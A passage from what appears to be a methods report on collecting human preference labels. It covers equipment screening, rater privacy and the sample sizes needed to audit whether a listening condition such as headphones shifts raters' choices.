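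Whether to exclude people with poor equipment, eyesight or hearing depends on the purpose of the data collection. Pinson and Janowski consider eyesight tests useful for fine-tuning video compression but undesirable for deciding whether a product is worth its cost, since its users will include people with impaired vision. Miyama and colleagues warn that the bank-card task may exclude people with motor or visual impairments who follow the instructions carefully. If a developer is sampling users' conditions, it is better to let people who fail an equipment check continue, pay them as usual and record the result so that the developer can analyse their labels separately.

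Detailed records also make raters easier to identify. In the Android study, an average phone model had only about 30 users. A rare model combined with the time of day could identify one person. Recording sound from the room would be more intrusive, because it could capture conversations. The app could instead calculate the room's noise level on the device and send only that number. For a public release, the developer could replace exact phone models with broad types and round the times.

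### An audit under a second condition

Before paying to control a condition, a developer can test whether it matters. The developer draws a random subset of pairs from the dataset and randomly assigns raters to judge them under either the usual condition or a second one, such as headphones instead of phone speakers. Both groups need to provide new labels, because comparing new labels with old ones would mix the effect of the headphones with any change in the raters.

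The developer should also decide in advance what to count, such as how often raters choose the louder clip. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the rates under the two conditions, the number of comparisons needed in each is about

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real shift.

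| Shift in the rate | Comparisons per condition |
|---|---|
| 50% to 52.5% | 6,270 |
| 50% to 55% | 1,560 |
| 50% to 61.2%, as for speech 6 dB louder | 305 |

Detecting a five-point shift therefore takes about 3,120 labels in total. At the pace of the text and speech study, this would take about 68 hours of work for written answers and 118 hours for spoken ones.

These numbers apply only if every comparison is independent. If each rater works under one condition and judges $m$ pairs, the developer must multiply them by $1+(m-1)\rho$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between one rater's choices. With 20 pairs per rater and a correlation of 0.05, the 1,560 comparisons become about 3,040. The increase is smaller if the developer recruits more raters and gives each one fewer pairs.

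Having the same people judge the same pairs under both conditions could reduce the number of labels needed. If about 32% of choices changed between the two occasions, as in the three-day repeat test in an earlier section, roughly 1,000 pairs judged twice would be enough. The collection would have to randomize the order of the conditions, and if people remembered and repeated their first choices, that could hide a real effect.

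An audit that finds no shift has a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points in either direction, given 1,560 independent comparisons per condition. The average shift can also be zero because changes cancel out, as when headphones make raters more likely to prefer the louder clip in some pairs and less likely in others. To detect such changes, the developer needs several labels for each pair under each condition. The developer also needs a second group under the usual condition, as in the reward-model experiment proposed earlier.
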